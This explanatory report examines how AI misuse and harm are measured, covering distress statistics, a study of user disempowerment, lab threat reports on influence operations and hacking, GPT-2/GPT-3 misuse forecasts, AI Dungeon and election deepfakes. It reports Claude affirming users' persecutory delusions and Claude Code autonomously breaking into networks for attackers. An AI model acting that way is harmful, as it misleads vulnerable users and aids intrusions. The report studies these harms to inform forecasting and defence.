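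Researchers without access to OpenAI's logs can study ChatGPT use by asking users to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) did this with people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a website that offers small paid tasks. Participants gave their complete histories, and a program in their browser removed names and contact details before the upload. The histories cover several years, so researchers can follow how each person's use changes, and they come with the person's age, gender and country. They are a poor source for estimating the harmful share of use, because people who have used ChatGPT for something like writing scam emails have a reason not to volunteer.

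OpenAI can link logs to survey answers itself, as it did for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. That study counted as heavy users the people who sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation, and its reported results cover only conversations in English. It found that a small minority accounted for most of the emotional use, but this may not apply to people who type.

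### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

The small percentages of users in distress that OpenAI published in October 2025 correspond to large numbers of people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time. The 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would then be about 1.2 million people, and the 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania about 560,000. Some people are in both groups, so adding the two numbers would overstate the total.

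OpenAI's weekly figures can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total would be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The weekly figure is compatible with either extreme, but the two would call for very different responses. In the first case, OpenAI could concentrate on a relatively small group of people in lasting trouble.

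The gap between these shares of users and the lower shares of messages depends on how much people write. Let $U$ be the share of users with at least one flagged message in a week, $M$ the share of messages that are flagged, and $n$ the average number of messages per user. Among $N$ users there are $MnN$ flagged messages and $UN$ flagged users, so

$$\text{flagged messages per flagged user} = \frac{M}{U}\,n.$$

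For psychosis or mania, $U$ is 0.07% of users and $M$ is 0.01% of messages, so $M/U$ is one seventh. If the average user sent 28 messages a week, a flagged user would have sent about four flagged messages. The formula doesn't work for suicide, because the 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The share of users would presumably be higher than 0.15% under the broader definition.

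None of these figures measures harm that ChatGPT caused. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use a chatbot, and OpenAI points out that such distress exists in every society. The figure of 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, out of 800 million users, therefore shows how many people in that condition receive the model's answers. To estimate the effect of those answers, researchers would need to know what happened to these people afterwards and what would have happened to similar people without ChatGPT.

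OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use. It doesn't give the rate before or after the update, so this figure can't be combined with the number of users to calculate how many people received such responses. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had received one each week before the update, their number would have fallen from 120,000 to 42,000. If 1% had, it would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200.

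In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would therefore exaggerate the problem, perhaps greatly. It is also uncertain what counts as a bad response, since the clinicians who graded the responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

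The estimates of distress also cover only a single period. OpenAI compared the updated model's responses with those of the version from 15 August 2025, but it published no earlier estimates of distress among users. Readers therefore can't tell whether signs of psychosis were becoming more common on ChatGPT, which matters if the product might be contributing to them. OpenAI expects the figures to change as it refines its definitions and methods. It would need to apply the old and new classifiers to the same conversations to separate a real change from a change in method.

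Even one such estimate gives the next model's developers a starting point for forecasting how often people in crisis will write to it. OpenAI has added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release safety tests.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues tried to come closer to measuring how a conversation affects the user. They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that those people have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Logs rarely show what a person's values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these.

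The researchers started with 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and treating it as an authority.

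The most common type of severe potential was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. The study also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as someone acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that Claude had written. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it.

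These figures differ in what they describe, and so do OpenAI's:

| Measure | Rate | Whose behaviour or condition it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% of messages | The user's |
| OpenAI: suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages | The user's |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe vulnerability | about 0.3% of conversations | The user's |
| Sharma and colleagues: severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | Mainly the model's |
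| Sharma and colleagues: signs of actual distorted beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | The user's, after the model's responses |

The rows can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT has more users in distress, because the units and definitions differ. Even within the disempowerment study, some labels depend on what Claude does and others on what the user does. A severe rating for distorted beliefs requires Claude to confirm a delusion or make something up, while a severe rating for distorted values requires the user to keep handing moral judgments to Claude. Training a model to stop confirming delusions could therefore reduce severe ratings for distorted beliefs without changing how often people ask for moral verdicts.

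Emotional use is another separate measure. In 2025, McCain and colleagues studied people who turn to AI for companionship and support, and such conversations may not harm the user at all. Sharma and colleagues therefore count emotional attachment as an amplifying factor, not as disempowerment. OpenAI treats it as a concern in its own right, but only when the user shows signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

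The accuracy of the severe ratings is hard to judge. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation that people had not labelled severe. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating on any measure, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

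The breakdown by subject is probably the most useful result for a forecaster. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment, as did roughly 5% of those on healthcare and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If we assume the software rate is 0.5%, moving five percentage points of traffic from software to relationships would raise the overall rate by about 0.4 percentage points, even if the model stayed the same.

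This also limits how well the results apply to other chatbots. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. That assumes a mix of subjects like Claude's, and a chatbot used less for programming and more for personal advice would probably have more such conversations.

User complaints would be a poor warning system. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received positive ratings more often than average. In the same feedback data, such conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. But the kind of people who submit ratings may also have changed over that year, and Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the increase.

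### Open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI can study their traffic because it passes through their computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can download and run the model themselves. The developer therefore has no record of most of the model's use.

OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single connection, offers a partial view that includes open-weight models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of its traffic. The paper found substantial use of open-weight models and describes the popularity of creative role-play as "outsized", given how many people assume that productivity tasks dominate. Coding assistance also stood out.

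Not all role-play is harmful. The category includes fantasy adventures of the kind that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged, as well as the explicit role-play that they often missed. Measuring use in tokens can also overstate how common role-play is. A chatbot usually processes the whole conversation again at each turn, so a story of 100 equal turns uses about 50 times as many tokens as 100 separate questions of the same length. Role-play could therefore account for most of a model's tokens even if most of its users never tried it.

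*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance study that uses OpenRouter data, shows how much measured shares of use can depend on the unit. In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 45.2% of requests and 48.4% of tokens but only 15.3% of spending. If a harmful use occurred only on open-weight models, and made up the same fraction of their requests as of their spending, its share of all OpenRouter use would be about three times as high by requests as by spending.

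The same study found that only 35.8% of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month. So when the maker of a popular role-play app switches models, it may move all of the app's users at once. The new model's developer could see the mix of uses change within a day, for reasons unrelated to its own customers or advertising.

OpenRouter's records omit people who run a model on their own computer, companies that host one on their own servers, and customers who buy access directly from a model's developer. People who want to hide what they do with a model have good reason to run it on their own computer, where no outside company keeps a log or can close their account. Harmful use could therefore be a much smaller share of the use OpenRouter records than of the use it doesn't.

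The overall share of an open-weight model's use that is harmful can depend mostly on use that the logs don't cover. Suppose that a router carries 20% of the model's use and that 1% of this traffic is harmful. The overall harmful share is 0.2% if none of the remaining use is harmful, and 4.2% if 5% of it is. Even a perfect count of the router's traffic would leave this 21-fold range, and only evidence about people who run the model privately could narrow it.

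## What laboratories' misuse reports can and cannot count

AI companies also publish threat reports describing people their investigators have caught misusing a model. These reports give details that aggregate logs leave out, such as who the users were and what they were trying to do. But a case reaches the public only if the company detects it, investigates it, works out who is responsible and decides to publish. Some kinds of misuse get through these stages far more often than others.

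### How a case gets into a report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's own systems detected many of them, and it learned of others from outsiders. For example, a tip from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian radio news in the Central African Republic. Outsiders can report only what they can see, so their tips are more likely to concern campaigns that are already public.

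Investigators then look for connections between conversations and accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach that focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". This works well against people who return day after day, but someone who asks one harmful question and leaves gives investigators little to follow, even if most misusers do the same.

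Careless users are easier to identify. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a Cambodian scam ring in which some members gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report hid their location but named their employers in conversation. More careful operators may lose their accounts without investigators learning who they were.

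The company then chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes exposing covert interference by authoritarian regimes as part of the company's mission, so OpenAI is probably more likely to publish a case about a state-backed campaign than one about a student harassing a classmate.

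Differences in how often misuse is detected and how often it is published multiply. Suppose 1,000 groups use a model for scams and 10 use it for state propaganda. The company finds 10% of the scams and 50% of the propaganda, then publishes 2% of the scam cases it found and 60% of the propaganda cases. Its report would describe two scams and three propaganda campaigns, although scams were 100 times as common.

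### Seven cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's February report describes seven cases. Four are influence operations, or covert attempts to sway public opinion, which OpenAI has worried about since it released the early language model GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI rated three of the four on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays within one community on one platform, while a Category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. A Category 6 campaign has triggered a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

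| Operation | Accounts banned | Evidence of effect | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | "A cluster" and one business customer | Scammers' messages suggest hundreds of targets at a time | Not rated |
| Fake lawyers offering to recover scam losses | "A cluster" | Scammers' messages suggest losses of thousands of dollars per victim | Not rated |
| Fake consultancy approaching US officials | "A small set" | No sign that anyone replied | Not rated |
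| Comments defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina | "A number" | Few reactions, but some articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | One | Articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | "A set" | One post with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
| Harassment of critics of the Chinese government | One | Mostly few views, some claims of silenced dissidents | Not rated |

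OpenAI gives an exact number of accounts for only two of the seven cases, one account in each. Even an exact count is a poor measure of an operation's size. The user in the Chinese case, whom OpenAI linked to law enforcement, mostly asked ChatGPT to polish status reports. According to these reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province, and the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments.

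The same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The refusal had lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

Counting harmful outputs does not measure their effect either. A single prompt produced seven posts for the Rybar network, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI thinks the difference in followers is a more likely explanation for the gap in views than anything about the AI-written text.

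OpenAI based its figures for the two scams mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims. Scammers who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate their takings, so the figures could be too high, even though OpenAI's reports miss other scams.

### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers two more influence operations. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Local staff, rather than AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research, and they apparently did not know who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT to help write scripts for audio recordings and forge documents that looked like leaks. Some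 of the resulting false stories became prominent enough that officials denied them.

The Russian accounts appeared to use ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A classifier applied to one conversation at a time might well label those conversations as ordinary office work.

Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished under the names of seven journalists the Iranian operators had invented. The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. These numbers don't measure readership. A republished article can count more than once, and many of the followers may never have seen any of the articles.

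OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5. It had never before reported a campaign it considers high-impact, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). None of the five influence operations it disclosed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rise could mean that such campaigns are becoming more effective, but the highest score tends to increase as more campaigns are reported, even if their effectiveness doesn't change. If one campaign in 50 reached Category 5, the chance of finding at least one would be about 10% among five campaigns and 64% among 50.

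The scale also measures how far the whole operation spread, not how much the model contributed to it. OpenAI gave an earlier Chinese operation a 4 for placing articles in Latin American media, although it could not measure how many people engaged with the articles and the operators may have paid to publish them.

### Accounts, people and victims

The number of accounts a company bans depends partly on how operators organise their work. Anthropic describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 fake news stories. It traced another operation, with about 70 fake news sites and at least 8,913 published articles, to a French advertising agency that used a single Claude account. Counting accounts would make the Bangladeshi operation look 29 times as large as the French one, although the French one produced about 30 times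 as many articles.

Some misusers have no account of their own to ban. Anthropic's report describes a politically motivated hacker who used Claude for a month entirely through stolen keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to the model. The hacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' rightful owners. This one person targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them.

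A count of operations also doesn't measure their severity. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) lists spying and weapons software among the September cases, and *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) reports that an Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces. That operation and the Bangladeshi fake news would each count as one.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools for attacks, mostly malware, and 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Such percentages are useful for deciding which kinds of hacking to test a model for. But Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts than these 832, which were chosen because it had enough detail to classify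 their techniques. To calculate the harmful share of accounts, a forecaster would also need the number of active accounts in the same period and an estimate of how many misusers Anthropic missed.

Reports to child-protection bodies are another possible numerator. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A report may concern an image the user uploaded or one the model produced, and only reports of model-produced images belong in a harmful-output rate. One user can also account for many reports, so the number of reports can't be used as a count of offenders.

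### Why bans rise

The number of accounts a company bans in a year is the product of three quantities:

$$B = N\,m\,d,$$

where $N$ is the number of active accounts, $m$ is the share of them that misuse the model, and $d$ is the share of misusing accounts that the company finds and bans. Suppose bans rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while the number of accounts grows by half. The growth in accounts explains a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2. Misuse may have become twice as common, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it, or some of both.

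Detection is probably improving. At an OpenAI event, two of the company's investigators, Ben Nimmo and Albert Zhang, described using AI agents to scale up investigations and spot suspicious patterns. If each investigator can now examine more accounts, bans will rise even without any change in how people behave.

Better detection can also change the apparent mix of misuse. Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 accounts a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but also point to more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered. The ratio of medium-or-higher-risk accounts to low-risk ones rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. With no change in the underlying population, the ratio would rise this much if the riskier accounts became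 about 2.5 times as likely, relative to low-risk ones, to enter the sample. That could happen if investigators concentrated on dangerous accounts, or if those accounts left more detailed records.

Companies could publish figures that would help separate these explanations. They know how many accounts are active, and they could estimate $m$ by reviewing a random sample of those accounts each year under the same rules. They could also run last year's detection system on this year's traffic. If the old system flags twice the share of accounts it did last year, better detection can't be the reason, although its rate of false alarms may have changed because the users did. Staff could measure $d$ directly by setting up test accounts that imitate known kinds of misuse and recording how many the company's systems catch.

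Outside tips can also help estimate how much misuse a company misses. Suppose a company's systems find 200 misuse networks in a year and outside groups independently identify 50, of which the company had already found 10. Its systems caught 20% of the networks that outsiders knew about. If they caught the same proportion of all networks, the total would be about 1,000. Ecologists estimate fish populations in lakes the same way. For misuse, the estimate would probably be too low, because networks that are conspicuous to outsiders may also be easier for the company to find. Anthropic already explains how it found each influence operation it publishes, so it could also report how many of its unpublished cases were found by both its own systems and outside groups.

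### Lower bounds and gaps in the record

Threat reports show that particular kinds of misuse occur, so a developer can test for them before its next release. The reports also give a lower bound on the amount of misuse, but the bound can be too low to be useful. Suppose OpenAI banned 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 0.00125%. If 0.5% of users were actually misusing it, the true share would be 400 times the bound.

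Reported cases give a lower bound on misuse only if investigators judged them correctly. In the fake consultancy case, OpenAI concedes that some of the requests resembled plausible recruitment emails, and it describes recruiting spies only as a possible aim.

Press coverage has different gaps. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind catalogued about 200 media-reported incidents of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Journalists usually learn of misuse when someone notices the result, so a fake video of a politician is more likely to make the news than a scammer's request for a translation. The company that runs the model can see the translation request but often can't see what follows. Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once the operation is live.

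Anthropic found that influence operations often fail to reach a real audience, partly because it banned several of them before they had time to build one. A forecaster who used the size of those audiences to predict what would happen without the bans would probably underestimate the harm.

### Whether AI mostly speeds up existing work

Companies have often concluded that malicious users mainly use AI to do their existing work faster. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI found such groups adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new workflows around it. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group had similarly reported that its Gemini models made such users more productive but gave them no novel capabilities. In the October 2026 disclosure, which Antoniuk quotes, OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian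 campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

The most serious hacking cases fit this description less well. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers connected Claude Code to standard security-testing tools. Claude Code then explored networks, broke into systems and moved between them, making many tactical decisions without waiting for instructions. People set the strategy and controlled the final removal of data. The attackers used 30 known techniques, fewer than several actors whom Guru and colleagues rated low-risk. The researchers still gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 because the attackers had AI link the stages of the attack together.

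By September 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its report. None depended on an entirely new technique, but several, including the attacks on European political organisations, involved work that Anthropic believes would previously have required a team. If AI lets one person do that work, it saves time and also makes possible attacks that person could not have carried out alone.

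The claim is therefore better supported for the methods people use than for who can use them. If AI only speeds up existing offenders, a forecaster can start from the number of people who already run scams or break into networks. If it also enables people who lacked the skill, that number is too low, and records of past crime won't show by how much.

Published cases can't show how often each of these happens. Anthropic chose notable and novel cases, which makes unusual uses of AI look more common than they are. OpenAI's remark about the pre-AI age concerned only two influence operations. The judgment that an attack would once have needed a team is an investigator's estimate, made without a comparison group. A better test would take a random sample of all banned accounts and establish what each person could do before using the model.

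## GPT-2 and GPT-3: the misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it saw

OpenAI wrote down how it expected people to misuse GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019, and GPT-3, a much larger successor that it began offering to customers in June 2020. It made both forecasts years before its first threat reports, and they are now old enough to compare with what followed.

### The staged release of GPT-2

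OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. OpenAI said there might be others it couldn't anticipate, and it didn't estimate when any of these uses would begin or how common they would be.

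OpenAI at first published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. It released the others over the next nine months, which gave it time to see how people used each one before releasing the next.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

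The credibility scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University. OpenAI released the full model partly because the scores rose only slightly between the two largest versions. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute also trained copies of GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism, and found that the copies could produce propaganda for them. These studies measured what GPT-2 could do for someone who wanted to misuse it, but not how many people wanted to.

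OpenAI looked for evidence of demand by monitoring forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns and consulting security experts. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted potential misusers into three tiers. People in the lowest tier had little skill and were motivated by ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build something like a spam tool. The top tier was well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored hackers.

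The researchers found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage and which had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical understanding. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that state-backed groups are hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

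Some outsiders had doubted from the start that the alarm was justified. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised OpenAI in February 2019 for hinting at dangers without supporting the claim. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a similar model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

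### What OpenAI found in GPT-3's use

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a longer list of possible misuses, including fraudulent student essays and abuse of legal processes. By then OpenAI had monitored forums for about a year and found no successful use of language models by low- or mid-skilled groups. It judged the threat from these groups "not immediate", but expected that to change if models became more reliable. For example, a propaganda bot that wrote nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to check its posts.

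This forecast was easier to check because GPT-3's customers had to send their requests through OpenAI's servers, whereas anyone could download GPT-2 and run it unobserved. OpenAI explains in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it first aimed its guidelines and detection systems at the risks it had predicted, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious code from Codex, its programming model. It later stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

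OpenAI made a different mistake in each of these two examples. Spam was on the 2019 list, so OpenAI had presumably expected medical promotions, but not so many. Racist role-play was not on the list. The closest entry was abusive content for social media, which needs an audience, whereas someone can role-play alone with the model.

OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's responses because it expected misusers to produce long misleading articles, as past propagandists had done by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

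OpenAI didn't publish how many cases of each type it found or how many accounts it examined. Its description therefore shows that misuse was more varied than it had expected, but not whether medical spam was more common than political disinformation.

### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from Latitude, a Utah startup and OpenAI customer, led to a kind of misuse that OpenAI's early lists had left out. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 using GPT-2 and switched to GPT-3 in July 2020. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI advertised the game as an example of GPT-3's potential and exempted it from the content filters that most customers had to use.

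In April 2021, OpenAI found through a new monitoring system that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were prompting it to write sexual stories involving children. Within days of the game's launch, Latitude's cofounder had acknowledged complaints about sexual content, and in the first months players reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI could have learned from the GPT-2 version what players were likely to do with GPT-3.

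A player who found a security flaw downloaded adventures from four days in April and searched 188,000 of them for sexually explicit words. About 31% contained some. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports the same person's estimates that about a third of adventures were explicit and about half were marked unsuitable for work. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, writes in *Moral hazard* (DT Next, first published in The New York Times) that an analysis found over 30% of players' conversations "explicitly lewd". That is probably the same analysis, so it adds little independent evidence. None of these figures measures how many stories involved children.

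Whether the rest counted as misuse depended on the rules in force at the time. Latitude allowed sexual stories about adults. Adler writes that OpenAI prohibited all erotic uses of its models after months of debate, and that in October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be allowed erotic content. Roughly a third of the adventures would have broken the ban on all erotic uses, but only an unknown fraction of that third would have broken a rule against sexual content involving children.

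Players did not ask for all of the harmful content in AI Dungeon's stories. In *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude, the game's developer, admits that it had trained the game's model on unsafe material, so the model sometimes introduced such content itself. Latitude banned some players for text they hadn't written. Counting harmful stories would therefore have overstated how often players asked for harmful content.

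The harmful share of GPT-3's use also depended on how popular AI Dungeon was compared with the products of OpenAI's other customers. If the game produced 5% of GPT-3's traffic and 31% of that was sexually explicit, explicit content from the game would make up about 1.6% of all traffic. Anyone forecasting the use of a model that other companies build on has to predict which products will succeed as well as what people will do with them.

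Latitude's first filter blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". According to Techdirt, a new arrangement replaced it in August 2021 and sent requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models. Explicit requests would then have become rarer in OpenAI's logs even if players made just as many.

### Imagined adversaries and ordinary demand

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director when it released GPT-2, examined why the forecast had gone wrong in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He recalls that the team had asked "what would an evil OpenAI do with this technology", but few groups have the skills and money of a leading AI laboratory. Clark thinks the most annoying and disruptive uses grew as simple interfaces such as ChatGPT became available to everyone else. The most disruptive was probably low-grade content produced to make money online, which OpenAI hadn't listed because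 it isn't malicious.

OpenAI had some of the right ideas in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse the model, though they couldn't predict when. They also discussed Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls had provoked into posting offensive messages. But they listed games and chatbots among GPT-2's beneficial uses, and their three tiers of malicious actors didn't obviously include paying players who wanted a game to write something vile.

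OpenAI had good reason to worry most about severe outcomes. A successful state propaganda campaign does more damage than a private racist story, so a company with limited staff might well prepare for it first. But the severity of a misuse is a poor guide to how common it will be. To predict that, a forecaster could start with what people already want and ask whether the model makes it cheaper or easier to get. For example, spammers had been advertising dubious medicines by email for years, and a model that can write many variations of an advertisement would obviously appeal to them.

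Clark also regrets the lack of experiments. OpenAI had tested whether readers believed GPT-2's fake news, but it had no comparable test of impersonation. Even a good test would have shown only whether the model was useful to an impersonator, so OpenAI would also have needed to estimate how many impersonators there were.

### Limited access and weak detection

OpenAI's failure to find early misuse of GPT-2 is weaker evidence against its fears than it may seem. OpenAI released the full model only in November 2019, so its report that month of no strong evidence of misuse was based on use of the smaller versions. Forum monitoring also can't detect groups that plan in private. Suppose 20 groups had misused GPT-2 and OpenAI had an independent 5% chance of noticing each one. The chance of noticing none would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

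Searching the internet for GPT-2's writing would have revealed little about its misuse. OpenAI built a detector that was about 95% accurate, but estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 95%, false alarms would have far outnumbered correct detections if GPT-2 had written only a small share of posts.

The evidence from GPT-3 is limited in a different way, because OpenAI vetted customers and kept a waiting list for most of the model's first two years. Rules aimed at political content may have deterred propagandists more than pill sellers, which would make the original forecast look worse than it was. But a detection system aimed at political content should have caught a larger proportion of political misuse than of other misuse, which would make the forecast look better. OpenAI's published account doesn't show which effect was larger.

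Influence operations appeared later, including Russian and Iranian campaigns in 2026 that OpenAI gave its highest impact ratings so far. The quiet years of 2019 and 2020 did not mean that propagandists had no use for language models.

### The 2024 elections

Fears of AI disinformation returned in 2024, when many countries held national elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired's database of political AI use. They were also checking their own earlier prediction that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation.

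They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Some of these were parodies, and in others candidates used AI openly, for example to translate a speech. Not all 39 were harmless, since they included chatbots that gave voters wrong information. Four of the deceptive cases were financial scams.

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, and none came to more than a few hundred dollars. In one well-known case, a recorded phone call used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A voice impersonator could have made the same recording. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI-generated content. AI therefore accounted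 for about one in eight of the fakes counted, though the true proportion may have been higher, because fact-checkers are more likely to miss a convincing AI fake than a crude edit.

The number of deepfakes is less certain. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases across 50 countries. But *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) collected 231 for the 2024 US presidential election alone. It counted individual images, videos and audio clips, and a single incident can produce many. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their database may have many gaps. Their review is better evidence of how people used the deepfakes that attracted attention than of how many deepfakes there were.

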